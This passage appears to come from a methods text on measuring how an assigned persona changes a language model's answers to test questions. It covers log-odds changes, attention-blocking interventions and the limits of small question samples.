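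The exact probabilities a model assigns to each answer can show a persona's effect even when the model's reply stays the same. Zhou and colleagues measure this effect as a change in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two answers' probabilities. Suppose a persona lowers the probability of the right answer to a two-option question from 90 to 60 per cent. The model still picks that answer, but its log odds fall from 2.2 to 0.4. Researchers can also use the probabilities to run the earlier checks for answer-channel failure, such as a shifted threshold or an answer letter that the model would not have written. The probabilities help much less in distinguishing in-character error from capability loss, because both lower the right answer's log odds.

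With access to a model's weights, researchers can read its hidden states, using the controls that probes need, and change its processing as it answers. Ren and colleagues blocked models from attending to the description of the user's attitude to risk while processing the colour options. This cut the unwanted shifts in colour choices by 72.1 to 87.8 per cent, but it also weakened the description's effect on choices about risk.

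Nobody seems to have tried the equivalent on test questions with a persona. The model would write its reasoning as usual, and the researchers would block its attention to the persona only while it chose the answer letter. If this restored the right answer, the persona had probably been interfering with the choice of letter rather than the reasoning. On an easy question, though, the model might just have solved the problem again while choosing.

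Even full access to the model doesn't help much when there are few questions. In the example, 18 were left after reading the traces and rotating the options. Using the voice-only instruction, seven of these were classed as in-character error and five as capability loss. Hidden states should contain the right answer more often in the group of seven, but comparing seven questions with five could detect only a very large difference. A proper test would need several thousand questions, or many personas with similar drops in score.
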